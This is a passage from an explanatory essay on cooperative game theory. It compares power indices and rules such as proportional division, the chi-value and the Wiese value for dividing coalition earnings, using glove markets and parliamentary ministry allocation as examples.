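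Confusing the two has led to real mistakes. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis used figures for the European Union's Council of Ministers to argue against power indices altogether. Four Mediterranean governments had Banzhaf indices that summed to about 0.32, but if they voted as a bloc, the bloc's index would be only 0.247. Why, Garrett and Tsebelis asked, would they ever form a bloc and lose power? Felsenthal and Machover accept that this would be a good question about shares of a prize. As a question about influence it is misplaced. On the unscaled measure, the bloc would decide the result with a probability of 0.355, which is higher than the sum of the four separate probabilities, 0.325, and far above what any of the four could manage alone. (They doubt that the sum means much in any case, since two governments can both be decisive in the same vote.)

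The largest party and a partner could divide ministries 7 to 1, but they would lack a reason to. The ratio compares how often each party would decide a vote if the others voted by coin toss, and it is unclear why that should entitle a party to ministries.

The Shapley-Shubik index at least addresses the right question, but Felsenthal and Machover are not convinced that it gives the right answer. There is no generally accepted theory of bargaining among more than two players, so the index has to rely on Shapley's conditions, which conflict with others that look just as reasonable. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that it may be impossible to give the idea of prize-sharing power a consistent mathematical form. That seems too pessimistic when the prize has a known size and a definite rule determines who can win it, but anyone who offers 6 to 1 as the true ratio of two parties' strength still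 has to justify it.

### The index as bargaining weights

A voting rule specifies which groups can win, but not what anyone wants or stands to gain, so it is odd to treat it as a game. In *Voting power*, a proposal for revising the whole approach, the economists Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano describe the original step of treating it as one as a sleight of hand that produced a game with no players.

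*Bargaining in committees as an extension of Nash's bargaining theory* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2006) models a committee whose members negotiate over a set of possible agreements, knowing that a winning coalition can enforce any agreement it supports. Nash's bargaining problem is the special case in which the voting rule is unanimity.

The derivation keeps Nash's conditions for a reasonable settlement. The players leave nothing on the table. Neither their names nor the units in which they measure their gains affect the result, and removing possible agreements that they would not have chosen anyway makes no difference. One new condition concerns the voting rule: a null player gets only its disagreement payoff. Together these conditions imply that the settlement maximises

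$$\prod_{i} (x_i - d_i)^{w_i},$$

where $x_i$ is what player $i$ gets, $d_i$ is its disagreement payoff and the weights $w_i$ depend only on the voting rule. Under unanimity the weights are equal, which gives Nash's solution. Under other rules the conditions so far leave some freedom in choosing them. Adding a version of Dubey's transfer condition removes that freedom, and the weights have to be the Shapley-Shubik indices.

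If the committee is dividing a prize of 1 and everyone gets nothing when talks fail, the product is largest when each player's share equals their weight. The ratio $w_i/x_i$ is then the same for every player, so moving a little of the prize from one to another can't raise the product. In the five-party parliament, the largest party gets 0.6 and the others get 0.1 each. If the parties value ministries differently, so that there is no common currency, the weights stay the same but the payoffs need not be in the ratio of 6 to 1. Handling this case is an advantage over applying the Shapley value directly, which requires a common currency.

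The derivation makes 6/10 much easier to interpret as bargaining power, but it rests on two assumptions, which Laruelle and Valenciano (2009) spell out in *Cooperative bargaining foundations of the Shapley-Shubik index*: the committee is looking for a consensus, and every winning coalition can impose any agreement. The second gives unlikely coalitions too much weight. The first fits a government poorly, since the largest party and one partner can take all the ministries and leave the other three parties with none. The two governing parties' figures sum to only 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 belongs to the parties outside the government, much as the missing 1/6 in the glove market belonged to C. The result therefore supports 6 to 1 as the ratio of the two parties' strength while all five are still negotiating, but using the same ratio inside a government requires a further argument.

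The result also depends heavily on the transfer condition, which is no easier to defend in a negotiation than in a table of swings. An alternative is to specify who makes which offer. Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Noncooperative foundations of bargaining power in committees and the Shapley-Shubik index*, studied several such procedures, assuming that all the players know everything relevant about one another. The Shapley-Shubik index emerged as a limiting case, but so did other power indices. As with the seller and the two buyers, the outcome depends on the procedure, and a party that doesn't like its index can reasonably ask why the talks should follow the procedure that produces it.

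### Alliances that nobody would join

The analysis so far ignores the five parties' political views. The largest party's index is only 6/10 because the other four could unite against it. But if one of those four is communist and another supports free markets, that alliance isn't a credible threat.

Garrett and Tsebelis (1996) made this objection about the European Union in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*. They imagine a council of seven governments with one vote each, in which five votes pass a measure. They place the governments on a line, numbered from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. Any five governments form a minimal winning coalition, so there are 21 such coalitions, and a power index gives each government a score of 1/7.

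But the coalition of governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 never forms without 5. Government 5 stands between 4 and 6, so it prefers any change to the existing policy that the other five all prefer, and nobody can stop it from voting in favour. Only three of the 21 coalitions have no gap of this kind: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Each government's power is its share of the 15 places in these three coalitions, which is 1/15 for governments 1 and 7, 2/15 for 2 and 6, and 3/15 for the three in the middle. A central government now has three times the power of an extreme one, even though all the governments have equal votes.

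Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, went further and called the problems "congenital". They argued that attempts to build preferences into the indices gave unstable and misleading results, and that no index could account for the advantage of making the proposals. They wanted researchers to model the sequence of moves instead.

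Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices are meant to exclude preferences. People who write a constitution should not fit it to the current quarrels of those who will live under it, because the quarrels will change. Britain and Spain might disagree sharply about fishing and largely agree on the next item. Equal voting power, like equality before the law, does not guarantee that everybody will do equally well.

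This is a good defence of power indices for designing a council, but not for dividing ministries between two parties after an election. The parties know each other, and we need to know which alternatives each had. For that purpose, Felsenthal and Machover themselves recommend starting from the bare voting rule and adding information about preferences.

The seven-government argument doesn't apply directly to cabinets either. Garrett and Tsebelis note that parties forming a government can exclude a party that stands between them, and have a reason to, since fewer partners means more ministries for each. A gap in the line therefore doesn't prove that a government can't form, and it matters less than which parties refuse to serve together.

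#### Striking out an alliance

The economist Tobias Hiller has studied power in parliaments where parties rule out certain coalition partners. *Measuring the Difficulties in Forming a Coalition Government* (Hiller, 2023) examines such exclusions in the parliaments of the Weimar Republic and in the German federal parliament since 1994.

To see the effect in the five-party parliament, suppose the largest party and one of the 50-seat parties refuse to govern together. A group can now have enough seats and still be unable to govern, so the game needs a new definition of winning. One option is that a group wins if some of its members have at least 136 seats between them and don't include both of the quarrelling parties. The quarrelling pair alone now loses. If the 30-seat party joins them, the group wins, because the largest party could govern with the 30-seat party and leave the 50-seat party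 out.

The largest party still completes a majority whenever it arrives third or fourth. When it arrives second, it does so only if the first party is one of the three it will work with. Its index is therefore 2/5 + 1/5 × 3/4 = 11/20. The 50-seat party it refuses now completes a majority only when it is the last to join the four-party alliance, which gives it 1/20. The other three parties share the remaining 2/5 equally and get 2/15 each.

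If any two of the smaller parties refuse to govern together, their four-party alliance cannot form, and every government must include the largest party. The largest party then completes a majority in every order of arrival except those in which it comes first, so its index rises to 4/5.

| Who refuses to govern together | Index | 130-seat party | One 50-seat party | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
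| Nobody | Shapley-Shubik | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Nobody | Banzhaf | 0.636 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| The 130-seat party and that 50-seat party | Shapley-Shubik | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.133 |
| The 130-seat party and that 50-seat party | Banzhaf | 0.565 | 0.043 | 0.130 |
| Any two smaller parties | Shapley-Shubik | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Any two smaller parties | Banzhaf | 0.789 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

In this example, the choice of index matters much less than the assumption about which alliances could form. The largest party's figure changes by less than 0.04 depending on whether the index counts orders or groups, but its Shapley-Shubik index changes by 0.2 if two small parties quarrel.

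The way the losses fall also makes it harder to justify using these figures as claims. When the largest party and a 50-seat party fall out, each loses 1/20, whichever of them refused to work with the other. That is a twelfth of the largest party's power and half of the other's. When two small parties fall out, all four small parties lose half their power, including the two that had no part in the quarrel, and the largest party gains everything they lose. This is sensible as a description of bargaining strength, but it is less obvious that the 10-seat party deserves fewer ministries because the 30-seat party won't work with one of the 50-seat parties.

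The Banzhaf figures also depend on which groups count as winning. One could exclude every group that contains both the largest party and the 50-seat party it refuses, even if a third party makes one of them unnecessary. Counting swings only in the remaining winning groups gives 7 for the largest party, 1 for the refused party and 2 for each of the others. The largest party's Banzhaf figure is then 7/14, or 0.5, compared with 0.565 in the table.

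Someone also has to decide which refusals to form a coalition are real, since parties have good reason to exaggerate before an election and to reconsider after it. Hiller records that the Christian Democrats and the Greens have governed together in several German states, as have the Social Democrats and the Left. For the Weimar Republic, Hiller rules out a coalition between the Nazi party and the conservative German National People's Party, and notes that this is controversial because the two formed one in 1933. Excluding an alliance is reasonable when it would break up the parties involved, much as A had no claim based on C if C's glove was the wrong size, but a campaign promise not to form an alliance is weaker evidence for excluding it.

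#### Weighting alliances by agreement

A less drastic approach is to weight each possible government by how well its members agree. Julia Belau does this in a draft paper, *Paths of Ideological Conflict* (2018), partly to answer Max Albert's complaint that power indices are a branch of probability theory with no factual content.

The facts come from the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that helps German voters compare parties. Before an election, each party marks about 38 statements as agree, neutral or disagree. For each statement, two parties score 2 points if they give the same answer, 1 if only one of them is neutral and 0 if they give opposite answers. Their closeness is their total divided by the maximum. Closeness can vary a good deal from place to place. At the 2017 elections, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed on almost 70 per cent in North Rhine-Westphalia and about 40 per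 cent in Schleswig-Holstein. For a larger coalition, Belau's simplest measure is the average closeness over all pairs of members.

A party's weakness is the total closeness of all the winning coalitions that exclude it, so a party is weak if the others can govern without it in many close coalitions. When no party is indispensable, a party's power is inversely proportional to its weakness.

In the five-party parliament, only one winning coalition excludes the largest party: the alliance of all four smaller parties. Seven exclude any given smaller party, since the largest party can win with one or more of the other three. If every winning coalition has a closeness of 0.6, the largest party's weakness is 0.6 and each smaller party's is 7 × 0.6 = 4.2. The ratio of the largest party's power to each smaller party's is therefore 7 to 1, the same as under the Banzhaf index. If the four-party alliance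 has a closeness of only 0.3, the ratio doubles to 14 to 1, and the largest party's index rises from 0.636 to 0.778.

This is more realistic than treating all alliances alike, and it avoids a sharp line between possible and impossible alliances. But the formula is very sensitive to small changes in closeness when the four smaller parties have very little in common. At a closeness of 0.06, the largest party has 0.946 of the power, and as closeness approaches zero, its share approaches 1. If the alliance of the four smaller parties is ruled out altogether, the largest party has only 0.8 on the Shapley-Shubik index, because it still needs a partner. A negotiator for the 10-seat party would have good reason to ask how the 0.06 was estimated.

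## Dividing in proportion to power

Once the members of a union agree on how to measure power, the most obvious way to turn the figures into shares is to keep their ratio. A member with four times the power of another gets four times as much. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues made this into a formal rule, the proportional partitional Shapley value. To apply it, compute everyone's Shapley value in the whole game, outsiders included, and then set the outsiders' figures aside. Rescale the members' figures to sum to one, and multiply by what the union earns. Player $i$ gets

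$$\pi_i(v,P) = \frac{\varphi_i(v)}{\sum_{j \in P(i)} \varphi_j(v)}\; v(P(i)),$$

where $P(i)$ is again the union to which $i$ belongs, and a null player gets 0. (The formula needs that last clause because the fraction would be 0/0 in a union of null players.)

In the glove game, this gives A 4/5 of the money and B 1/5. In the five-party parliament, the largest party and a 50-seat partner have figures of 6/10 and 1/10, so they get 6/7 and 1/7. If there are 21 ministries, the largest party gets 18 and its partner gets 3. The 10-seat party would also get 3 if it were the partner instead.

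The same procedure works with Banzhaf weights. Raw swing counts give the same shares as the scaled index, because only their ratio matters. A has three swings and B has one, so they get 3/4 and 1/4. The largest party has 14 swings and its partner has 2, so they get 7/8 and 1/8. Banzhaf weights therefore give A less money than Shapley weights do, but give the largest party more ministries.

| Union | Shapley weights | Banzhaf weights | Aumann-Drèze value |
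|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4/5, 1/5 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Largest party and one smaller party | 6/7, 1/7 | 7/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Largest party and two smaller parties | 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 7/9, 1/9, 1/9 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| All four smaller parties | 1/4 each | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |

Suppose the largest party governs with a 50-seat party and the 30-seat party, and the 30-seat party walks out. Under the Aumann-Drèze value, the largest party's share drops from 2/3 to 1/2 and the remaining partner's triples, from 1/6 to 1/2. This happens because the largest party can no longer play two partners off against each other inside the government, and the value does not account for its possible threat to bring the 30-seat party back. Under proportional division, the largest party's share is six times its remaining partner's both before and after the walkout. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues think this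 should please politicians, who dislike drastic changes.

Counting outside options doesn't always help the strongest member. In another parliament from the same paper, one party has two votes, three parties have one each, and a majority needs three. The Shapley values are 1/2 for the big party and 1/6 for each small one. If the big party governs with two small ones, proportional division gives it 3/5, less than the 2/3 it gets under the Aumann-Drèze value. Its share is smaller because the two small parties, which can't form a majority without it inside that government, could have formed one with the third small party in the whole parliament.

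The shares also depend on the assumptions about who will work with whom. If the largest of the five parties and one 50-seat party refuse to govern together, the largest party's share in a government with any other single partner falls from 6/7 (about 0.86) to 33/41 (about 0.80). If two of the smaller parties refuse to govern together instead, the largest party's share rises to 16/17 (about 0.94).

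### The conditions behind the formula

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues proved that theirs is the only rule that makes each union divide exactly its own worth and also meets three conditions.

- If all the players are in one union, everyone gets their Shapley value.
- A null player gets nothing.
- Any two members of a union get shares in the same ratio as they would if all the players were in one union.

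The proof starts with the case where A, B and C are all in one union. The first condition then gives A 2/3 and B 1/6, a ratio of 4 to 1. By the last condition, A and B must keep that ratio in a union without C. Their shares must sum to 1, so A gets 4/5 and B gets 1/5. The same argument works for any union with at least two members who aren't null players. In the remaining cases, the null-player condition and the union's worth determine the shares directly.

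The null-player condition adds little to the ratio condition. Written without fractions, the ratio condition says that A's share in the smaller union times B's share in the union of everyone equals B's share in the smaller union times A's share in the union of everyone. If B is the hat owner, who gets 0 in the union of everyone, and A's share there is not 0, then the hat owner must also get 0 in a union with A. But if the hat owner forms a union with the owner of an equally worthless scarf, both sides of the equation are 0 whatever the shares are. A rule could then make one of them pay the other a unit, and only the null-player condition prevents this.

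Proportional division therefore avoids the awkward case in which the hat owner had to pay A for A's better alternatives. A and the hat owner earn nothing together, so both get nothing. However, A's alternatives then don't count at all in that union. Casajus and La Mura (2023), in *Null players, outside options, and stability*, later proposed another rule for the same class of games that also gives null players nothing.

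The Banzhaf version meets the null-player and ratio conditions but fails the condition that the rule agree with the Shapley value when the union includes everyone. In that case it would give A 3/5 instead of 2/3. That condition is the only reason the theorem gives to prefer Shapley weights to Banzhaf weights. Someone who accepts Felsenthal and Machover's distinction between influence and prizes has a better reason, since the union is dividing a prize.

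These conditions come close to restating the rule, because they name the Shapley value and require the shares to keep its ratios, whereas Shapley's own conditions don't mention a formula. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues also give a characterisation that doesn't name the Shapley value. It requires that nobody gets a negative share, null players get nothing, interchangeable members of a union get equal shares, and a weighted form of additivity holds. The weighted form undoes the rescaling, turning A's 4/5 back into 2/3, and requires the resulting figures to add up across games. This applies additivity to the measure of power rather than to the money, so it is at least as hard to defend as the original condition.

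### Why keep the ratio?

A's and B's values leave 1/6 of the money unassigned, the part that corresponds to C. Proportional division gives A four-fifths of this remainder, so A gets an extra 2/15 and B an extra 1/30. B may accept that A is more powerful and still ask why A should get most of the remainder. Splitting it equally would preserve the difference between their values instead of the ratio.

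Compared with sharing a surplus or shortfall equally, proportional division is better for the stronger player when there is a surplus and worse when there is a shortfall. In the market where one player owns two right gloves, that player and a partner have values of 1 and 1/2 but only 1 to divide, so they must give up 1/2 between them. Under proportional division, the stronger player gives up 1/3 and the weaker 1/6, leaving them with 2/3 and 1/3. If each gave up 1/4 instead, they would have 3/4 and 1/4.

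In the doctoral thesis *Valores coalicionales en juegos cooperativos con utilidad transferible*, Costa Bouzas (2015), who helped devise the rule, defends preserving ratios on the ground that this is the usual practice in business and finance. Dividends, for example, give someone with four times as many shares four times as much money. But shareholders have paid for their shares, and A hasn't paid for the existence of a second left glove. Costa Bouzas also concedes that there is support for dividing a surplus equally, since the Shapley value does this in pure bargaining problems, where there are gains only if everyone agrees.

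A more principled defence comes from asking what should happen to the shares when the total changes. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency*, study a simpler rule that divides what everyone earns together in proportion to what each could earn alone. (It is no use to A and B, who earn nothing alone.) Suppose two people could earn 30 and 10 separately and 60 together. The rule gives them 45 and 15, and it is the only one that meets two requirements. If the joint total changes and nothing else does, both shares must change by the same factor. And if the 40 they could have earned separately comes out of the joint total, each person's share must fall by what that person could have earned alone. Taking out 40 leaves 20, a third of the original total. So if the first person's share is $x$, then

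$$x - 30 = \tfrac{1}{3}x,$$

and $x$ is 45. The same reasoning gives the other person 15.

Funaki and colleagues point out that a different requirement, covariance, leads naturally to a different rule. Covariance requires, among other things, that if one person brings an extra income of 20 to every group, that person's share rises by exactly 20. A simple rule that satisfies it gives each person what they could earn alone plus half of the gain from working together, which here means 40 and 20. Proportional division does not satisfy it. With the extra income, the two could earn 50 and 10 alone and 80 together, so the second person's share would fall from 15 to 13.33 only because the first person's income had risen.

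The argument about changing totals is of limited help to A. Suppose a collector offers 2 for the pair that A and B can make, while a pair with C's glove would still sell for 1. The Shapley values become 7/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 for C, so A and B should now divide the money 7 to 4. The ratio was 4 to 1 before the total doubled, and it has changed because C is now a worse substitute for B. This is sensible, but it means the ratio doesn't stay the same when only the union's earnings change.

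The ratio does stay the same if A and B fix their power figures first and the total changes afterwards. Suppose the buyer of their gloves leaves a tip of 1/2. At the old ratio, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.1. The case for ratios looks weakest here, because the threat of selling with C helps explain how they divided the price but had nothing to do with the tip. Proportional division is easier to defend when the members agree in advance to split whatever they earn by fixed percentages, as partners in a firm often do.

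### Clinics and firms

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues illustrate the rule with two invented applications. In one, a health ministry lets villages in a thinly populated region form unions, and builds a clinic for every union with at least 5,000 inhabitants. Five villages have populations of 4,230, 3,160, 2,120, 2,005 and 1,355. If a union is worth 1 when it qualifies and 0 when it doesn't, the villages' Shapley values are 4/12, 3/12, 2/12, 2/12 and 1/12. The ministry puts each clinic at the weighted centre of its union's villages, using the villages' shares under the rule as the weights.

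Suppose the largest and smallest villages form one union and the other three form another. Each union qualifies. Under the Aumann-Drèze value, the largest and smallest villages get equal weight because neither can qualify without the other, and the clinic goes halfway between them. Proportional division gives them 4/5 and 1/5, which puts the clinic a fifth of the way from the largest village to the smallest. In the other union, proportional division gives weights of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, compared with 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 under the Aumann-Drèze value.

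The proportional sites are much more sensible, but that may have little to do with bargaining power. Weighting the villages by population would put the first clinic about 24 per cent of the way along the line instead of 20 per cent, and would give weights of 0.43, 0.29 and 0.28 in the other union, almost the same as the proportional weights. The ministry in the example prefers Shapley values because small differences in population, such as the one between 2,120 and 2,005, don't affect them, but rounding the populations would also remove such differences. How far patients have to travel depends on where they live, not on which villages could have joined forces to get a clinic.

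The other application is a better fit. A regional government funds joint projects between firms, and each firm can take part in only one. The government has estimated what every group of firms could earn. Alone, four firms could earn 36,000, 24,000, 24,000 and 18,000, in thousands of dollars. A group earns the sum of its members' separate earnings plus a percentage that depends on how well they work with others. The first firm adds 15 points to the percentage, the second and third add 20 each, and the fourth adds 5. Firms 1 and 2 together earn 60,000 plus 35 per cent, or 81,000, and firms 3 and 4 earn 52,500. If these two pairs form, each has to divide its own earnings.

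| Firm | Earnings alone | Shapley value | Proportional division | Aumann-Drèze value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 53,975 | 45,972 | 46,500 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 41,125 | 35,028 | 34,500 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 41,125 | 31,704 | 29,250 |
| 4 | 18,000 | 26,975 | 20,796 | 23,250 |

Under the Aumann-Drèze value, each pair splits the gain from working together equally. Proportional division moves 528 from firm 1 to firm 2 and 2,454 from firm 4 to firm 3, because firms 2 and 3 would be more useful to the other firms than their current partners would. The change in the first pair is less than 1 per cent of the money, so a government could reasonably decide that it doesn't justify the work of estimating what every possible group is worth. In the second pair, though, firm 4 loses nearly half of the 5,250 it would have gained from cooperating under an equal split.

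Proportional division is easy to justify in this example because the regulations already require the government to consider each firm's importance to the whole sector, which makes the firms' other possible partners relevant. The regulations don't specify ratios, but Alonso-Meijide and colleagues recommend them as the simplest way to comply. Costa Bouzas compares several rules on the same figures and concludes that any of them could be the most suitable, depending on the context.

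### Where proportional division goes wrong

Proportional division can leave a weak but necessary partner with very little. With one right-glove owner, A, and three left-glove owners, A gets 9/10 and B, the left-glove owner who trades with A, gets 1/10. With eight left-glove owners, B gets 1/65, although A still can't sell anything without a left glove. In the market with two scarce gloves and four plentiful ones, the owner of a scarce glove gets 11/13, or 0.85, compared with 0.72 and 0.80 under the two earlier rules. In a crowded market, proportional division is therefore open to almost the same objection as the core, which left B with nothing.

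A split in the opposition has a similar effect in parliament. Suppose the largest party governs with a 50-seat party, and the 30-seat party outside the government splits into parties with 20 and 10 seats. The largest party can still win with any one of the others, but now five parties have to unite to defeat it instead of four. A general formula in Casajus and Kohl's lecture gives the largest party a Shapley value of 2/3 and each of the others 1/15. The 50-seat party's share of the ministries therefore falls from 1/7 to 1/11. Under this rule, shares don't depend on how the outsiders group together, but they can depend heavily on how many separate outsiders there are.

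The rule also applies only to monotonic games, in which adding members never lowers a group's worth. In these games every player except a null player has a positive Shapley value, so the ratios make sense. If a newcomer can lower a group's worth, the ratios can become absurd. An example is the version of the parliament in which any group containing both the largest party and a 50-seat party it refuses counts as losing, even if the group could win without one of them. The refused party can then turn a winning group into a losing one by joining it. Its Shapley value is −2/5, and each of the other four parties has 1/10. If the four smaller parties form a government, their values sum to −1/10. Under the formula, the refused party would receive four times as many ministries as exist, and each of its three partners would receive a negative share equal to the total number of ministries.

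Restricting the rule to monotonic games avoids this, but it doesn't ensure that members do at least as well as they could alone. Suppose A has an umbrella that sells for 1, and B and C have one shoe each from a pair that sells for 1. The Shapley values are 1 for A and 1/2 each for B and C. If A and B form a union, they earn 1 from the umbrella, and proportional division gives A only 2/3 of it. B gets the other 1/3 despite contributing nothing, because B could have sold the shoes with C. Under the Aumann-Drèze value, A would keep the whole price of the umbrella, so A would prefer to leave a union that divides proportionally. *Stability for Coalition Structures in Terms of the Proportional Partitional Shapley Value* (Carreras Escobar and Magaña Nieto, 2024) examines which coalitions would be stable under the rule.

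A related problem is that a 4-to-1 split makes the players' threats to leave unequal. If B left the pair and A were then alone, A would lose 4/5, whereas B would lose only 1/5 if A left. In the bargaining that leads to the Shapley value, two players can threaten each other with equal losses by leaving. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues show that only the Aumann-Drèze value balances such threats inside every union. A can correctly reply that C would be available if B left. That is the reason for counting outside options, but it doesn't by itself imply a ratio of 4 to 1.

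Finally, the rule is not additive, so a member's share can depend on whether the members divide their earnings all at once or in parts. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues prove this with two games that amount to the glove market and the market for the umbrella and shoes. If A and B divide the proceeds of each market separately, A gets 4/5 from the gloves and 2/3 from the umbrella, a total of 22/15, or about 1.47. If they treat the two markets as one, A's power is 2/3 + 1 = 5/3 and B's is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. They then divide their total earnings of 2 in a ratio of 5 to 2, so A gets 10/7, or about 1.43.

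The Shapley values add up correctly across the two markets. The discrepancy comes from rescaling them by 6/5 in the glove market, by 2/3 in the other market and by 6/7 when the two are combined. A therefore wants two separate deals and B wants one. If there were no shoes and A had an umbrella to sell, they would want the opposite, because A would get 4/5 + 1 = 1.80 from separate deals and 20/11, or about 1.82, from a combined one. The sums are small, but A and B would have to agree on what counts as a single deal before they could use the rule to divide anything.

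## Adjusting equal or inside shares for outside options

If A and B kept the difference between their Shapley values instead of the ratio, they would not need to agree on what counts as a single deal. A's value is 2/3 and B's is 1/6, a difference of 1/2. If they divide 1 and keep that difference, A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4.

This division is the χ-value (chi-value), which Casajus proposed in 2009. Each member of a union starts with its Shapley value in the whole game, and the members then split the remainder equally:

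$$\chi_i(v,P) = \varphi_i(v) + \frac{v(P(i)) - \sum_{j \in P(i)} \varphi_j(v)}{|P(i)|},$$

where $|P(i)|$ is the number of members in the union. A and B have 1/6 left over, so each adds 1/12 to its own value. If the members' values sum to more than the union earns, the fraction is negative and every member gives up the same amount. C has a value of 1/6 in a union that earns nothing, and gives up all of it. In their lecture for Wiese's course, Casajus and Kohl cheerfully admit that this makes the Shapley value fit the union's earnings by "a brute force attack".

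In the five-party parliament, the largest party and a partner have values of 0.6 and 0.1, which leaves a remainder of 0.3. Each gets its own value plus half the remainder, so the largest party gets 3/4 and its partner 1/4. If there are 20 ministries, they get 15 and 5, whereas proportional division would give the largest party about 17. The two rules differ only in how they divide the remainder, so their results are further apart here than in the glove market, where the remainder is smaller.

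### Equal gains from a split

The argument for the χ-value rests on Casajus's splitting condition, which requires that players who stay together after a split all gain or lose the same amount. Casajus combines it with four milder conditions: local efficiency, symmetry within unions, additivity, and a weaker null-player condition, which requires a null player to get nothing only when all players are in one union.

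Suppose that A, B and C start in one union. The four milder conditions are then the same as Shapley's, so A gets 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each. When C leaves, A's and B's shares must change by the same amount:

$$x_A - \tfrac{2}{3} = x_B - \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Since $x_A + x_B = 1$, A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4. Any coalition structure divides up the full set of players, so the same two steps determine the shares in every game.

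The condition applies, for example, when the 30-seat party leaves its government with the largest party and a 50-seat party. Under the χ-value, the largest party starts with 2/3 of the ministries and its partners with 1/6 each. When the 30-seat party leaves, the two remaining parties each gain 1/12 of the ministries, half of what the 30-seat party gave up. Under proportional division, the largest party would take six-sevenths of the vacated ministries.

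Anyone who prefers ratios will object that equal gains are what is in dispute. Casajus and Kohl list a characterisation that partly answers this objection by replacing the splitting condition with a much weaker one. A split may change the members' shares by different amounts, but it must preserve their ranking, including ties. They add the condition that each player keeps its own earnings if every group earns only the sum of what its members earn separately.

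To see why this is enough, suppose B has a side income of 1/2 that B would bring to any group. B's Shapley value rises to 2/3, the same as A's, so in a union of all three they get equal shares. They must still get equal shares after C leaves, so they split the glove money and the side income, 3/2 in total, into 3/4 each. By additivity, B's 3/4 is the side income of 1/2 plus 1/4 from the gloves, while A's 3/4 all comes from the gloves.

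Proportional division also preserves the order of the shares, and it avoids this conclusion only because it isn't additive. Anyone who accepts additivity and the other mild conditions therefore has a strong reason to accept 3/4. Additivity is the hardest of Shapley's conditions to defend as fair, but it is easier to defend here, because without it A and B can gain or lose by bundling their deals.

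### The last member takes what remains

Wiese had proposed a different rule in 2007, with government coalitions in mind. As in the calculation of the Shapley value, the players enter a room one at a time. Every member of a union except the last to arrive gets what it adds to the players already in the room, including any from outside the union. The last member gets whatever remains of the union's own earnings.

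| Order of arrival | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Only the order A, C, B gives a different result from the Shapley calculation. C completes a pair in that order, but A and B keep their own earnings, so the 1 goes to B because B arrives after A. B therefore gets all of C's Shapley value of 1/6, and A gets exactly its own Shapley value. According to Wiese, a player whom every winning group needs also gets exactly its Shapley value in any voting game, as long as that player's own union wins.

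In the five-party parliament, where no party is indispensable, the rule gives the same 3/4 and 1/4 as the χ-value. The largest party arrives before its partner in half of the orders. In 6/20 of all orders, it completes a majority while its partner is still outside, and it collects everything. In the other half, the partner arrives before the largest party and completes a majority only when it comes fourth and the largest party fifth, which happens in 1/20 of all orders. The largest party collects everything in the remaining 9/20 from that half, so its share is 6/20 + 9/20 = 3/4.

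The rules agree only by coincidence. If the largest party governs with two smaller parties, Wiese's rule gives it 7/10 and each partner 3/20. When one partner walks out, the largest party gains 1/20 and the remaining partner gains 1/10. These gains differ, so the rule violates the splitting condition. The glove example shows why someone might want a rule to violate it. In a union of all three players, A could have paired with C, but B could not. Wiese points out that under his rule, the player who could have earned more with the person leaving does worse from the departure.

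The main complaint about the rule is that the condition behind it is hard to accept on its own merits. It concerns games that earn 1 only if all the members of some set $T$ take part. If those players are spread over several unions, and union $C$ contains some of them, the other members of $C$ must pay them a total of

$$\frac{|C \cap T|}{|T|} \cdot \frac{|C \setminus T|}{|C \cup T|}.$$

Casajus and Kohl call this "technical, non-intuitive", but the two fractions are probabilities. The first is the chance that the last player from $T$ to arrive belongs to $C$. The second is the chance that, among the players in $C$ or $T$, the last to arrive is a member of $C$ who isn't in $T$. So the formula describes the joining procedure in the simplest games, and gives no independent reason to accept that procedure. The splitting condition, by contrast, is a principle that A and B could discuss before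 knowing what shares it would give them.

### How much weight the alternatives get

When two players are in a union and a third is outside, the rules differ only in the weights they place on two comparisons. A's share can be written as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[v(\{A,B\}) + p\,\bigl(v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\})\bigr) + q\,\bigl(v(\{A,C\}) - v(\{B,C\})\bigr)\Bigr],$$

and B gets the rest. The weight $p$ applies to what A and B could each earn alone, and $q$ to what they could each earn with C. The table includes the α-value, a rule that Abe introduced in September 2026.

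| Rule | $p$ | $q$ | A's share of the glove money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Drèze value | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Wiese value | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| χ-value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| α-value | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Wiese writes that outside options are as important as inside opportunities under the χ-value, and not quite as important under his own. In an exercise he sets his students, Max and Onno both love Ada. Max and Ada are worth 6 as a couple, Onno and Ada 4, and Max and Onno 1. Nobody is worth anything alone. If Max and Ada get together, the Aumann-Drèze value gives them 3 each. The other values give Ada more because she could produce 3 more with Onno than Max could. She gets 3.5 under the Wiese value, 3.75 under the χ-value and 4.5 under the α-value, and Max gets the rest of the 6.

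Casajus and Kohl's lecture also treats the weight on outside options, $t$, as adjustable. Setting $t = 0$ gives the Aumann-Drèze value, $t = 1$ gives the χ-value, and anything in between gives a mixture of the two. In the glove game, A receives $1/2 + t/4$. Only the splitting condition requires $t = 1$. A mediator who feels that C should count a little, but finds 3/4 too generous, could choose $t = 1/2$ and give A 5/8, though it would be hard to justify that weight over 0.4.

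#### Claims against the other members

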